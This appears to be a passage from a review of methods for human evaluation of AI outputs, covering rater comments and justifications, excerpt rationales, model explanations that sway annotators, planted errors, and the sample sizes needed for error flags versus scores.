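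The researchers then had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the better revision without information about the error. In the 205 cases where Gemini 3 Flash fixed the error only when given a comment, the judge chose the corrected version 54.6% of the time and the uncorrected one 39.0%. The judge did worse on comments from real conversations. Those comments raised the share of complaints that Gemini 3 Flash resolved from 70% to 89%, but when only the revision made with a comment resolved the complaint, the judge chose it just 34% of the time.

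The same planted errors were easy to spot when nothing else differed. A judge then chose the original answer over the flawed one at least 96% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that stylistic changes distract the judge from the correction. The 205 errors may also have been unusually difficult. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it chose the corrected version 87.7% of the time for errors that Qwen3-8B could fix alone, but 72.2% of the time for errors it could fix only with a comment. Either way, a developer who relied on a model's comparisons could wrongly conclude that user comments are useless.

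The paper's title overstates the results for planted errors, because Gemini 3 Flash fixed most of those errors without any comment. The results from real conversations support the title better but are less reliable. When humans checked whether a revision had resolved the complaint, their agreement with the judge had a kappa of only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors.

The model that planted the errors also wrote the comments about them, whereas real users often miss errors. Many real comments also don't describe a general fault. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan, the first recipe wasn't wrong. An automatic filter classed only 47.9% of users' critical comments as relevant to other people who might ask the same question. The experiment shows how useful a correct comment can be, but it doesn't measure how often users write one.

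### Do people know why they chose?

People's stated reasons may not be their real ones. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings and explain their choice. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

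Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their judgments by naming whatever cause seems plausible, because they don't observe the real causes directly. On this view, people are right when the real cause happens to be an obvious one. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that an item's position may have been only one of several causes, and that people may have denied its influence to avoid looking silly.

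In another of their experiments, on the halo effect, students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating. Their dislike of him had lowered their opinion of these traits, but they claimed that the traits had made them dislike him. A rater who dislikes the stiff tone of a flu answer might similarly believe that the answer is less accurate.

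A rater's comment may not give the real cause of the score, which is a problem for anyone who uses comments to explain scores. When Clark's crowd workers mentioned grammar, they may have been describing their theory of how machines write rather than what influenced their guesses. This matters much less for finding faults. "The daily maximum is double the safe limit" is a claim about the answer, so a pharmacist can check it whether or not it caused the rater's low score.

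In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues wrote that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, yet no research programme was continuing its work. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) adapted one of Johansson's experiments to AI evaluation. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI responses, and in 200 trials the researchers secretly swapped a person's choice before asking for a justification. Some people did not report the swap, though some of them gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they may have partly noticed. An evaluator who receives only the final label and a fluent justification can't tell that anything went wrong.

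### When explaining changes the choice

Asking annotators for a reason may also change their judgment. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' preferences for strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed the reasons for their preferences agreed less with the experts than students who didn't. In a second study, 243 students judged college courses, and analysing reasons again moved their choices away from expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons can focus people on the wrong criteria.

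Rating every attribute of every course also moved students away from expert opinion, in this case because they gave more moderate ratings and distinguished less between the courses. Forms that ask for many separate scores could have the same effect.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often have no settled preference and construct one on the spot from cues in the context. If so, asking raters for a reason could act as one of those cues and affect the preference they form. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that the new attitudes people form after analysing their reasons might be better informed, but suggest that the analysis can also have negative consequences.

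The jam result may not apply to factual errors, because a rater can quickly look up the limit for paracetamol but can't find a correct answer about jam by reflecting. A rater who has to justify a top score for accuracy might look the limit up. Explaining therefore seems more likely to help with faults that raters can check, and to do harm on matters of taste such as tone. Designers who are unsure can ask for the rating before the reason, let the rater then change the rating, and keep both versions.

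### Checking what raters read

A comment is more credible if the rater has read the output. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) measured reading by blurring the text of 1,000 prompts, each with two responses, so that raters had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. Three crowd workers judged each pair, and 300 people took part.

The workers often chose before they had finished reading. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the response they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose, mostly near the end. If the flu answer's warning about cold remedies came last, a worker could miss it and reject the answer for leaving it out.

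Workers reread something in 54% of trials. They reread the response they chose in 38.4% of trials and the one they rejected in 25.4%, perhaps as a final check on their choice. Workers who agreed with each other reread more often, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the responses more often, which may just mean that those pairs were harder to judge.

After each choice, workers selected a reason from a list, such as "More Accurate" or "More Concise". de Langis and colleagues didn't compare these reasons with what each worker had read, but their data are public, so someone else could, for example by counting how many workers who chose "More Accurate" had read both responses to the end.

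Mouse tracking has limits as a check. Some participants in a pilot study complained that it slowed their reading, so people may skip more text than they normally would. It also can't show whether a reader understood the text, since a rater could spend several seconds on "8,000 mg" and see nothing wrong with it.

### Reasons written by a chatbot

A rater can paste both flu answers into a chatbot and ask it to write the comment. This does little harm if the rater has already spotted the wrong dose and only wants help with the wording. But if the chatbot writes the whole comment, the developer receives a model's judgment labelled as a human one. The chatbot may well find the wrong dose, but it is less likely to find errors that models tend to miss, and those errors are a major reason for paying people to look.

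The comment is even less useful if the rater picks A at random and asks the chatbot to justify the choice. A chatbot can argue convincingly for either answer, so its explanation is no evidence that the rater read the answers. The explanation would also easily pass a filter for vague or copied text like the one Clark and colleagues used.

Asking for voice notes would make it harder to paste in a chatbot's text, though a rater could still read it aloud. Planted errors are a weaker test of attention than they used to be, because the chatbot may find them. Records of how raters read could help, since a detailed comment is suspicious if the rater's mouse never reached the second half of the answer. Raters who have to write a paragraph about every answer, including the flawless ones, have a good reason to use a chatbot. Designers can also reduce that temptation by accepting rough notes and letting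 raters leave the box empty.

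## Does giving reasons make raters agree more?

An optional comment box saves raters time, but a required one might make them judge more carefully. If so, they should make fewer careless mistakes and agree more often, even if nobody reads what they write.

The evidence is easy to misread because "giving reasons" can mean several things. A form can require raters to give reasons for their own judgments, or it can show them reasons from another rater or a model. Raters who only explain their own judgments still work independently, but raters who all read the same reason may agree just because they read it.

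### Requiring an excerpt

The clearest evidence that requiring a rationale helps comes from web search. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers judge how relevant web pages were to a search topic, such as the effect of heat on dogs. In the standard task, workers chose one of four levels from "Definitely Not Relevant" to "Definitely Relevant". In another version, they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support their choice.

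The study extends an experiment first reported in 2016 by McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, in *Why Is That Relevant?* It covered 700 pages, with five judgments per page in each version. The researchers measured accuracy against labels from expert assessors. These are the results after reducing the scale to relevant or not relevant:

| | Label only | Label and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.61 | 0.79 |
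| Accuracy of one rater | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five raters' majority vote | 84% | 92% |

The researchers ignored the excerpts when calculating these figures, so the improvement came just from asking for them. Finding an excerpt seemed to add little time for experienced workers. Those who completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without. They made about half of the judgments but were only 8% of the workforce, and their times started much higher and fell more slowly when they had to find an excerpt. In an earlier study of film reviews that Kutlu and colleagues cite, highlighting evidence doubled the time annotators needed. An evaluator who hires many people to judge a few outputs each should therefore expect to pay for the extra work.

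The agreement and accuracy figures are hard to reconcile, though. If raters who are each right 65% of the time made independent mistakes, two of them would agree on 0.65² + 0.35² ≈ 55% of pages, a kappa of about 0.09. A kappa of 0.61 would mean that they mostly made the same mistakes. But a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most raters share, and here it raised accuracy from 65% to 84%. Every measure improved, but the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

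### More care or less cheating

Kutlu and colleagues suggest two reasons why excerpts might help. Looking for evidence may make raters think harder. Requiring an excerpt also makes cheating less attractive, because finding a plausible excerpt for a random label takes about as much effort as judging the page honestly, and an employer can check the excerpt. The experiment can't separate these causes because it measured only the results.

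If excerpts mostly discourage cheating, trained raters who already take the task seriously have little to gain from them. The study accepted anyone who wanted to work and used no test questions, so it probably included more careless raters than a panel of pharmacists would.

Requiring excerpts doesn't stop all cheating. In *Crowd vs. Expert*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) collected about 25,000 judgments with excerpts and found that 11.5% used text from a different document. A simple program can detect this, so the requirement at least exposes some careless work.

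Pay also complicates the comparison. In a pilot for the 700-page study, the researchers paid 5 cents for a label and 10 cents for a label with an excerpt. In the main study, they paid 5 cents for either. Impatient workers may have avoided or abandoned the excerpt task, leaving more of it to patient workers. Others may have stayed and rushed, which would have made the excerpts look less useful than they are.

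The researchers could check part of this explanation using the 43% of the data that remained after a later loss. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 74.7% among inexperienced workers and from 63% to 78.5% among experienced ones, so a larger share of experienced workers can't explain the improvement. But workers with similar experience can still differ in patience and care. A better test would randomly assign people to the two tasks and record who quit.

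### From web pages to model outputs

A rater can justify calling a web page relevant by copying the passage that makes it relevant, and can justify calling the flu answer unsafe just as easily by copying "8,000 mg". Raters who think an answer is safe have no comparable passage to copy, since one correct sentence doesn't show that the others are correct.

Workers in the search study had this problem with irrelevant pages. Some copied a passage about an unrelated subject, and others wrote "N/A". Kutlu and colleagues considered dropping the requirement for irrelevant pages but kept it because workers might otherwise choose "not relevant" to save effort. Similarly, requiring evidence in a safety evaluation only from raters who report a fault would make passing an answer the quickest option, which would lower recall.

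The evidence for written reasons is weaker than for excerpts. In an image-labelling study by Chang and others (2017), described by Kutlu and colleagues, asking for written justifications did not by itself make the labels more accurate. Drapeau and others (2016) had workers justify their answers and then reconsider them after reading an opposing argument. This generally improved accuracy, but spending the same money on more workers improved it further.

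Written reasons can still be worth collecting for their content, since a rater who notices an omission has no text to copy. These experiments predate ChatGPT, and both proposed causes are weaker if raters can get the evidence from a chatbot.

### Reviewing another rater's evidence

Kutlu and colleagues also tested a two-stage design. One worker labelled a page and supplied an excerpt. Four others then saw the page along with the label and excerpt, which the form attributed to someone called Tom. They said whether they agreed with Tom, chose a different label if they disagreed, and explained their decision.

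The reviewers agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.85. One rater and one reviewer together reached 85% accuracy, and one rater and four reviewers reached 96%. Five people who each supplied their own excerpt reached 92%.

Excerpts let reviewers catch mistakes they would miss from the label alone. In one case, a worker marked a page "Definitely Not Relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, but copied a passage about dogs that needed new homes. The reviewer noticed the contradiction and corrected the label.

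However, the reviewers' agreement isn't comparable with that of people who work alone, because some of the 0.85 may come from all four having seen the same label and excerpt. If all four approved everything Tom did, they would agree perfectly but be only as accurate as Tom. These reviewers did more than approve labels, since the study reports that review corrected 82% of the first raters' errors and introduced no new ones. Those figures imply 96% accuracy, so they presumably describe the four reviewers' combined verdict rather than a typical reviewer.

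The name could also influence reviewers. Kutlu and colleagues point out that reviewers might make assumptions about Tom's sex or culture, or come to see him as reliable after checking many judgments attributed to him that came from many workers.

Reviewing is efficient because the reviewer can concentrate on the excerpt. That works for checking whether a page contains something useful, but not for checking whether an answer contains anything dangerous. If Tom approves the flu answer and quotes its clear explanation of how paracetamol works, reviewers who check only the quotation will agree with him and miss the wrong dose. As with a model's marks, it would be safer for reviewers to judge the whole answer before they see Tom's verdict.

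### Matching excerpts

If accurate raters tend to choose the same passages, evaluators could use overlap between excerpts to identify good judgments. In the study of 700 pages, discarding judgments whose excerpts overlapped too little with the others raised majority-vote accuracy from 92% to 96%.

The 2018 study, which covered about 5,000 pages, did not reproduce this result. The same filter lowered the accuracy of a majority vote from 79.9% to 77.9%, and that of a vote weighted by raters' estimated reliability from 79.8% to 74.9%. The studies differed in how they chose and displayed pages, among other things, so it is unclear why their results differed.

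Filtering by overlap is questionable, though. Two people can find a page relevant because of different paragraphs, and people who correctly reject a page could copy almost any part of it. The filter could do more damage with model outputs. If four raters approve the flu answer and quote its advice on rest, while a fifth rejects it and quotes "8,000 mg", the filter discards the fifth.

The accuracy figures also depend on the expert labels, which are not always right. When two of the researchers reread 200 pages where the crowd's majority had disagreed with the expert, they sided with the expert only 51.5% of the time. For a search about folk remedies for a sore throat, the expert apparently did not count home or herbal remedies. The crowd's broader reading seems just as reasonable, but it counts as an error in the accuracy figures.

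### Telling errors from legitimate disagreement

Reasons can help distinguish a mistake from a defensible difference of opinion. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators judged whether the second statement in each of 500 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. They could choose more than one label but had to write a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's reasons, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label.

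One item paired a text in which newspaper preprints might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece" with the statement that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because 5 or 6 cents is not $5. Two others judged that the text neither implied nor contradicted the statement, because it gives only a minimum price. The first annotator later rejected their own reason, although two of the other three accepted it.

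Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the annotators who gave it later stood by their reason. By this standard, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors. The researchers then measured agreement after dropping the labels that failed each kind of check:

| Labels kept | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| All | 0.35 |
| Those whose own annotator accepted the reason | 0.50 |
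| Those for which at least two of the other three annotators accepted the reason | 0.69 |

Alpha rose because the researchers removed labels. Nobody relabelled anything, so this doesn't show that writing or reading reasons made anyone agree more. Removing the labels that most people reject will almost inevitably make the remaining labels agree better, even when the majority is wrong. The rise to 0.50 is more informative because annotators rejected their own work. But they could see other people's reasons by then, so some may have given in to the majority.

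Annotators still disagreed a fair amount after rejecting their own mistakes, with an average of 1.5 different labels per item. The researchers had chosen these items because people had disagreed about them before, so less disagreement may remain on other tasks.

The reasons also helped only modestly with finding errors. When the researchers ranked the labels by how often the other annotators had accepted the reasons for them, 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels were real errors. Ranking by the votes of 100 crowd workers found 35. But counting how many of the four annotators had chosen each label found 42, so most of the advantage over the crowd did not come from reading reasons.

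Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the same data to study where errors come from. Their model separates the item's difficulty, the annotator's lasting habits and momentary lapses such as distraction. They fitted the model with two definitions of error.

When any departure from the consensus label counted as an error, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error. For a typical annotator, the chance of an error rose from roughly 6% to 35%. This result is partly circular, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from patterns in the annotations. When only labels that their own annotators later rejected counted as errors, ambiguity slightly lowered the odds of an error. Under this second definition, differences between items almost disappeared and differences between annotators became much larger.

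Someone using the consensus definition would conclude that the items need rewriting, while someone using the annotators' own verdicts would look more closely at the annotators. The right definition depends on the question. There is a correct answer for the maximum dose of paracetamol even if every rater gets it wrong, but people can reasonably disagree about whether an answer sounds too blunt.

### The same label for different reasons

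Raters can also give an output the same label for different reasons. Two people might both give the flu answer a 2, one because the dose is dangerously wrong and the other because the answer is too long. Kappa counts this as agreement, although only one of them has caught the dose error. If both notice the error but one gives the answer a 1 and the other a 3, kappa counts this as disagreement.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues note that this happened in LiveNLI, an earlier dataset of labels and written explanations. To see how common a more extreme version can be, consider the 2018 search study, in which the researchers read the excerpts for 1,000 crowd judgments on their 200 disputed pages. About half of the judgments matched the researchers' labels, but 27.1% of those matches looked accidental, as when a worker chose the right label but copied text from another document. The rate is probably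 lower on pages where the crowd and the expert agreed.

In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) compared annotations from 744 participants in six groups defined by age and ethnicity. Participants labelled the sentiment of reviews or answered common-sense questions, and highlighted the words that supported their choice. The groups' highlights differed even on items where all six groups had chosen the same label. In the review tasks, young Black participants' highlights overlapped least with those of the other groups.

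Raters can highlight different words for the same reason. One question asked where people would stand in a line outside, with a bus depot as a possible answer. One person might highlight "people standing" and another "a line outside" while thinking much the same thing. An evaluator who wants to know whether raters found the same fault should compare what their highlights or comments refer to, not just how many words they share. For the flu answer, counting how many raters mention the dose would be enough.

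### Explanations from a model

An evaluator can give raters a model's explanation instead of asking them for reasons. Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Closing the Loop*, where people labelled 200 Instagram captions as sponsored or not. Some participants also saw key words and a short explanation from GPT-3.5, for example that a discount code suggested a brand partnership. The explanation did not include the model's label, but a reader could often guess it.

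Seven raters worked without explanations and eight worked with them; four were in both groups. With explanations, the share of posts on which all raters agreed rose eight percentage points to about 54.5%, a relative increase of 17.2%. Alpha rose 15.65% in relative terms.

The evidence that accuracy improved is much weaker. The researchers measured accuracy only on posts that disclosed their sponsorship, for example with the hashtag #ad. It rose from 90.62% to 93.75%, which fits 29 and 30 correct answers out of 32, so the improvement may be a single post. The study has no reliable answer key for the undisclosed advertisements, which are the hard cases.

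People's labels also moved towards the model's. Among the four people who labelled posts both with and without explanations, the majority label matched GPT-3.5's on 78.5% of posts without explanations and 87% with them. They had seen the same posts twice, which may have affected the result. Among legal experts, the match was 77.5% without explanations and 92% with them, but a different pair of experts worked in each condition.

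Bertaglia and colleagues had told GPT-3.5 to favour "sponsored" when it was uncertain. When people saw the model's explanations, the share of posts they labelled as sponsored rose from 54.6% to 59.8%. They may have found more hidden advertisements, or they may have picked up the model's bias. The researchers warn that annotators can agree while consistently making the wrong judgment.

An experiment with known answers shows how a model's arguments can mislead people. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, took 100 common-sense questions and chose the right answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against every answer. People then rated how plausible each answer was from 1 to 5 after reading one or both arguments. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study. The table averages the results from the two sets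 of questions:

| Arguments shown | Right answers | Wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| For | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Against | 3.00 | 1.90 | 1.10 |
| Both | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Arguments for an answer made wrong answers seem more plausible but right answers less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that an argument for something obvious can make people wonder why it needs defending. Arguments against an answer lowered plausibility ratings for both right and wrong answers, but more for right ones. For example, one question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o argued against the right answer, the bedroom, by saying that many people share one.

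In all three conditions, people distinguished right answers from wrong ones less clearly than the earlier raters had. Some of that change could come from differences between the two studies. But within the later study, switching between the arguments for and against moved the average ratings by about 0.9 points for both right and wrong answers.

If every rater reads the same persuasive explanation, they may all shift their ratings in the same direction, even when the explanation is wrong. Agreement could then rise while accuracy stays the same or falls. The studies by Palta and colleagues and Bertaglia and colleagues together suggest this possibility, but neither shows it, because the first didn't measure whether raters agreed more and the second couldn't properly measure accuracy.

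Suppose that 20 of 100 medical answers contain a wrong dose. Two raters working alone each catch ten of these errors and raise no false alarms, and both catch five of the same errors. Together they find 15 errors. They agree on 90 answers, which gives a kappa of 0.44.

Now suppose a model correctly explains ten of the errors but defends the other ten doses as safe, and both raters accept its reasoning. Each rater still catches ten errors, but both now catch the same ten. Kappa rises to 1, each rater's recall stays at 50%, and their combined recall falls from 75% to 50%.

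Models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o make fewer mistakes, so raters who follow their explanations may well become more accurate. But if every rater followed the model, kappa would be 1 whether the model was right about all 20 doses or only ten. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator could plant some wrong doses and have raters record a judgment both before and after they read the explanation. Errors that raters caught before reading it but accepted afterward would show where the explanation had misled them.

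## Finding rare and localized harms: the formats compared

Whether an evaluation would catch a dangerous answer depends on how many answers people judge and what share of the errors they find. High agreement between raters doesn't show that it would catch one.

### How many ratings each format needs

Suppose model A makes a harmful error in 2% of its answers and model B in 1%, and the two are otherwise equally good. A developer wants to find out that A is worse. A common standard is 5% significance and 80% power. If the models were equally safe, the test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time, and if A really is worse, the test will detect it 80% of the time. With one rating per answer, the number of ratings the developer needs for each model is

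n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d² = 15.68 × SD² / d²

where d is the difference to detect and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratings vary. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power.

If a harmful error lowers the overall score by half a point on average, the two models' mean scores differ by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 points, which is the difference in error frequency times the penalty. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the developer needs 15.68 / 0.005² ≈ 627,000 ratings per model to detect this difference.

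For preferences, assume that a flawless answer beats a flawed one 75% of the time and that votes on all other pairs split evenly. If the errors occur independently, only A is flawed in 1.98% of pairs and only B in 0.98%. B then wins 50% + 25% × (1.98% − 0.98%) = 50.25% of the votes. The variance of an even vote is 0.25, so distinguishing 50.25% from 50% takes 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025² ≈ 314,000 pairs.

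An error flag is a yes-or-no answer to the question of whether an output contains a harmful error. The variance of a flag that raters raise with probability p is p × (1 − p). If they flag every harmful error and nothing else, the developer needs 7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300 answers per model. The table adds two less perfect groups of raters:

| Format | Model A | Model B | Sample needed |
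|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.005 points lower | – | 627,000 per model |
| Pairwise preference | wins 49.75% | wins 50.25% | 314,000 pairs |
| Flags, perfect recall | 2% flagged | 1% flagged | 2,300 per model |
| Flags, 50% recall | 1% flagged | 0.5% flagged | 4,700 per model |
| Flags, 50% recall, 2% of sound answers also flagged | 2.96% flagged | 2.48% flagged | 18,000 per model |

Even the worst group of flaggers needs only about a thirty-fifth as many ratings as overall scoring. So flagging would still take less rater time in total if each flag took thirty times as long as a score.

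These results depend on the assumptions, some of which put scores and preferences at a disadvantage. If every harmful error lowered the overall score by four points instead of half a point, scores would need only 9,800 ratings per model. But raters can only deduct four points every time if they notice every error, and raters that attentive would need only 2,300 flags. If the flawless answer always won, preferences would need about 78,000 pairs. Using the same prompts for both models would also reduce the number of ratings needed if the models' scores were correlated. A correlation of 0.5 would halve it.

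Ordinary preferences require so many pairs mainly because nearly all the votes depend on tone, length and other matters unrelated to the harmful error, rather than because raters compare answers. If raters called every pair a tie unless exactly one answer contained a harmful error, and then always chose the other answer, they would need only about 2,300 pairs, the same number of answers per model as with perfect flags. A developer who already uses a pairwise form could therefore add a question about which answer is safer, although this would still not reveal errors that both answers share.

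The assumption that the models are otherwise equally good matters most. If A is also slightly friendlier, it could score higher despite making twice as many harmful errors. Collecting more ratings would then only make the developer more confident in the wrong model.

Flags are vulnerable to false alarms. If raters wrongly flag just 2% of sound answers, the sample needed nearly quadruples, because sound answers far outnumber flawed ones. In 10,000 answers from A, raters who find half the errors would correctly flag 100 answers and wrongly flag 196. Having an expert recheck the flagged answers is an efficient remedy. With 4,700 answers per model, raters would raise about 256 flags in total. If the expert judged all of them correctly, 4,700 answers per model would again be enough.

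### Sixteen labels for four chatbots

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, tested several formats on the same conversations. Students held 400 conversations with four chatbots, and paid annotators judged them in four ways:

- scoring each conversation from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including consistency and overall quality
- scoring every chatbot turn on the same eight qualities
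- choosing the better of two conversations on each quality
- marking every turn with 16 yes-or-no labels, such as "self-contradiction", a method the researchers call ABC-Eval

Using 32 conversations from each of four chatbots, the researchers counted how many of the six possible pairs of chatbots differed significantly on each measure at the 5% level. The label for factual errors separated all six pairs, and the label for self-contradiction separated five. Overall quality separated only one pair when annotators scored whole conversations, and only one when they compared them.

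Adding up the results for all the measures gives a fuller picture:

| Method | Significant differences found |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no labels for each turn | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| Scores for each turn | 26 of 48 (54%) |
| Scores for each conversation | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| Comparisons of conversations | 6 of 48 (13%) |

Scores for each turn did about as well as labels, which suggests that much of the advantage comes from judging small units rather than from answering yes or no. But labels also record what went wrong, while a low score for a turn, like a low score for the flu answer, doesn't identify the problem.

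The gap between labeling turns and scoring whole conversations may be smaller than the table suggests. Each conversation contained about 15 chatbot turns, and a chatbot that misunderstands a topic may repeat the mistake in several of them. If the significance tests treated the turns as independent, they overstated how much evidence the turns provide. The labels that Finch and colleagues recommend keeping also took longer, a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation compared with 2.8 minutes for scoring the whole conversation. A developer could score more than five times as many conversations for the same money.

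More scores would not necessarily reveal the same failures, though. The students who had talked to the chatbots also rated the conversations, and a chatbot's handling of facts was generally a poor predictor of their ratings, even though factual errors differed between every pair of chatbots. Violations of common sense were among the strongest predictors, perhaps because anybody can spot them.

The label for antisocial turns (insulting, hateful or very vulgar ones) separated none of the pairs, because the chatbots almost never produced such turns. Finch and colleagues point out that the students were cooperative and that similar chatbots reliably become offensive when people provoke them.

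The remedy here is to change the prompts rather than the form. Suppose a harm occurs in one answer in 10,000 and raters notice it half the time. If they check 4,700 answers, there is a 79% chance they will record no cases. If prompts designed to provoke the harm raise the rate to 2%, they will record about 47. The developer can then study the failure, but can't use those prompts to estimate how often ordinary users encounter it.

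### When another format does better

Fine-grained judgments aren't always the most sensitive. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared five methods on three pairs of chatbots. They expected one model in each pair to be better, and considered a method more sensitive if it favoured that model more often. The table shows the range of win rates for three questions: which chatbot people preferred, which seemed more human and which was more interesting. It leaves out the fifth method, in which people compared conversations that each chatbot had held with itself.

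| Difference between the chatbots | Compare each turn | Compare conversations | Judge each turn alone | Score the conversation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of replies | 74–84% | 77–85% | 52–60% | 58–65% |
| Number of parameters | 49–55% | 56–61% | 52–59% | 60–66% |
| Training on dialogue | 85–93% | 54–70% | 60–64% | 70–73% |

Comparing single turns worked best when one chatbot lacked training on dialogue. Smith and colleagues suggest that its replies made little sense in context, which was obvious to someone in the middle of the conversation. Side-by-side formats worked best when the chatbots differed in the length of their replies, probably because the difference was easy to see. When the chatbots differed in size, scoring whole conversations worked slightly better than the other formats.

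But a higher win rate doesn't mean a more accurate judgment. If people prefer long replies, a side-by-side layout will strengthen that preference and so appear more sensitive, even if the long replies contain more errors. The study also covers only three pairs of older models, and some of the smaller differences between methods could be noise.

People's final score for a conversation tracked their judgments of the later turns more closely than those of the earlier ones, which Smith and colleagues see as a possible recency bias. A localized harm might therefore affect the final score less if it comes early than if it comes at the end, as when a chatbot recommends 8,000 mg of paracetamol in its first reply and then chats pleasantly for five more.

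### Planted bugs

None of these comparisons shows how many errors the annotators missed. Researchers can measure this by planting errors or reusing known ones.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code without knowing where the bugs were. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to criticize answers, caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did.

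The form let the contractors write whatever they liked. McAleese and colleagues attribute most of the gap to three causes: the contractors made fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know a particular software library, and some of the bugs were hard to find. The first is the easiest to address by changing the format, for example by asking for a judgment on every function in the program.

The AI reviewers also raised many more false alarms, including bugs that did not exist and trivial complaints. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. The edited reviews contained more false alarms than those written by contractors alone, but fewer than the AI reviews. Longer reviews generally caught more bugs and raised more false alarms, whoever wrote them.

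The choice of test errors affects the measured recall. The inserted bugs were harder to find and, on average, more severe than the natural bugs that human raters had already caught. Recall measured on the inserted bugs may therefore underestimate recall on everyday mistakes. But recall measured on the natural bugs is probably too high, because that set excludes every bug the original raters missed. Inserted errors can also be too easy to find, such as a passage of random words in a translation. Ideally, a developer should insert several kinds of errors and report recall for each.

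McAleese and colleagues also looked for errors in real training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT claimed to find a problem in an answer, people reviewed the answer together with the criticism, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check, a second rater who saw no criticism gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

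The two percentages have different denominators, so they don't show that CriticGPT quadrupled the number of errors people found. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized. If it had criticized a quarter of all the answers, it would have exposed errors in 6% of them. Some reviewers may also have accepted a criticism because it sounded convincing. Still, the result shows that a "flawless" rating is weak evidence that an answer has no errors.

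### How many false alarms to accept

OpenAI later built a more capable code reviewer for everyday use and deliberately gave up some recall. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that programmers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. They judge a comment by its expected value:

value = P(correct) × benefit − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

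The same formula can help an evaluator decide how sure raters should be before they flag something. Suppose checking a flag costs $5 and a false alarm costs another $5 in lost time. If catching a dangerous dose is worth $1,000, raters should flag it when the chance of being right is more than about 1%. If fixing a clumsy sentence is worth $6, the chance needs to be about 91%. Guidelines that tell raters to "flag only clear errors" set the same threshold for both, which is sensible for style but probably much too strict for doses.

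Trębacz and colleagues similarly distinguish between uses. When they check code automatically to train a model, they try to catch as many mistakes as possible and accept false alarms. In deployment, they want a few reliable comments, and programmers changed their code after 52.7% of them. That figure gives some indication of false alarms but doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. The team's recall test is also limited because it covers only issues that people had already identified.

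### Judging a summary clause by clause

Reviewers of code had to search whole programs for errors. Raters may find more of the errors if they must judge each small piece in turn. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tried this with 120 long summaries of short stories and biomedical articles. The researchers divided the summaries into short units, often clauses, and three people judged whether the source supported each unit. A summary's score was the share of its units that had support. For comparison, three people also scored each summary as a whole.

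On a 100-point scale, the average standard deviation between people's scores fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories. For the biomedical articles it fell from 11.8 to 7.3, or from 11.7 to 9.3 for summaries that could not copy long phrases from the source. Both methods ranked the summarization systems in the same order.

Closer scores don't always mean that people noticed the same errors. Suppose the flu answer has 40 clauses and one gives a wrong dose that could kill someone. A rater who catches the error scores the answer 97.5, and a rater who misses it scores it 100. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that giving every clause equal weight is a limitation. A developer can largely avoid it by reading the list of rejected clauses instead of the average score.

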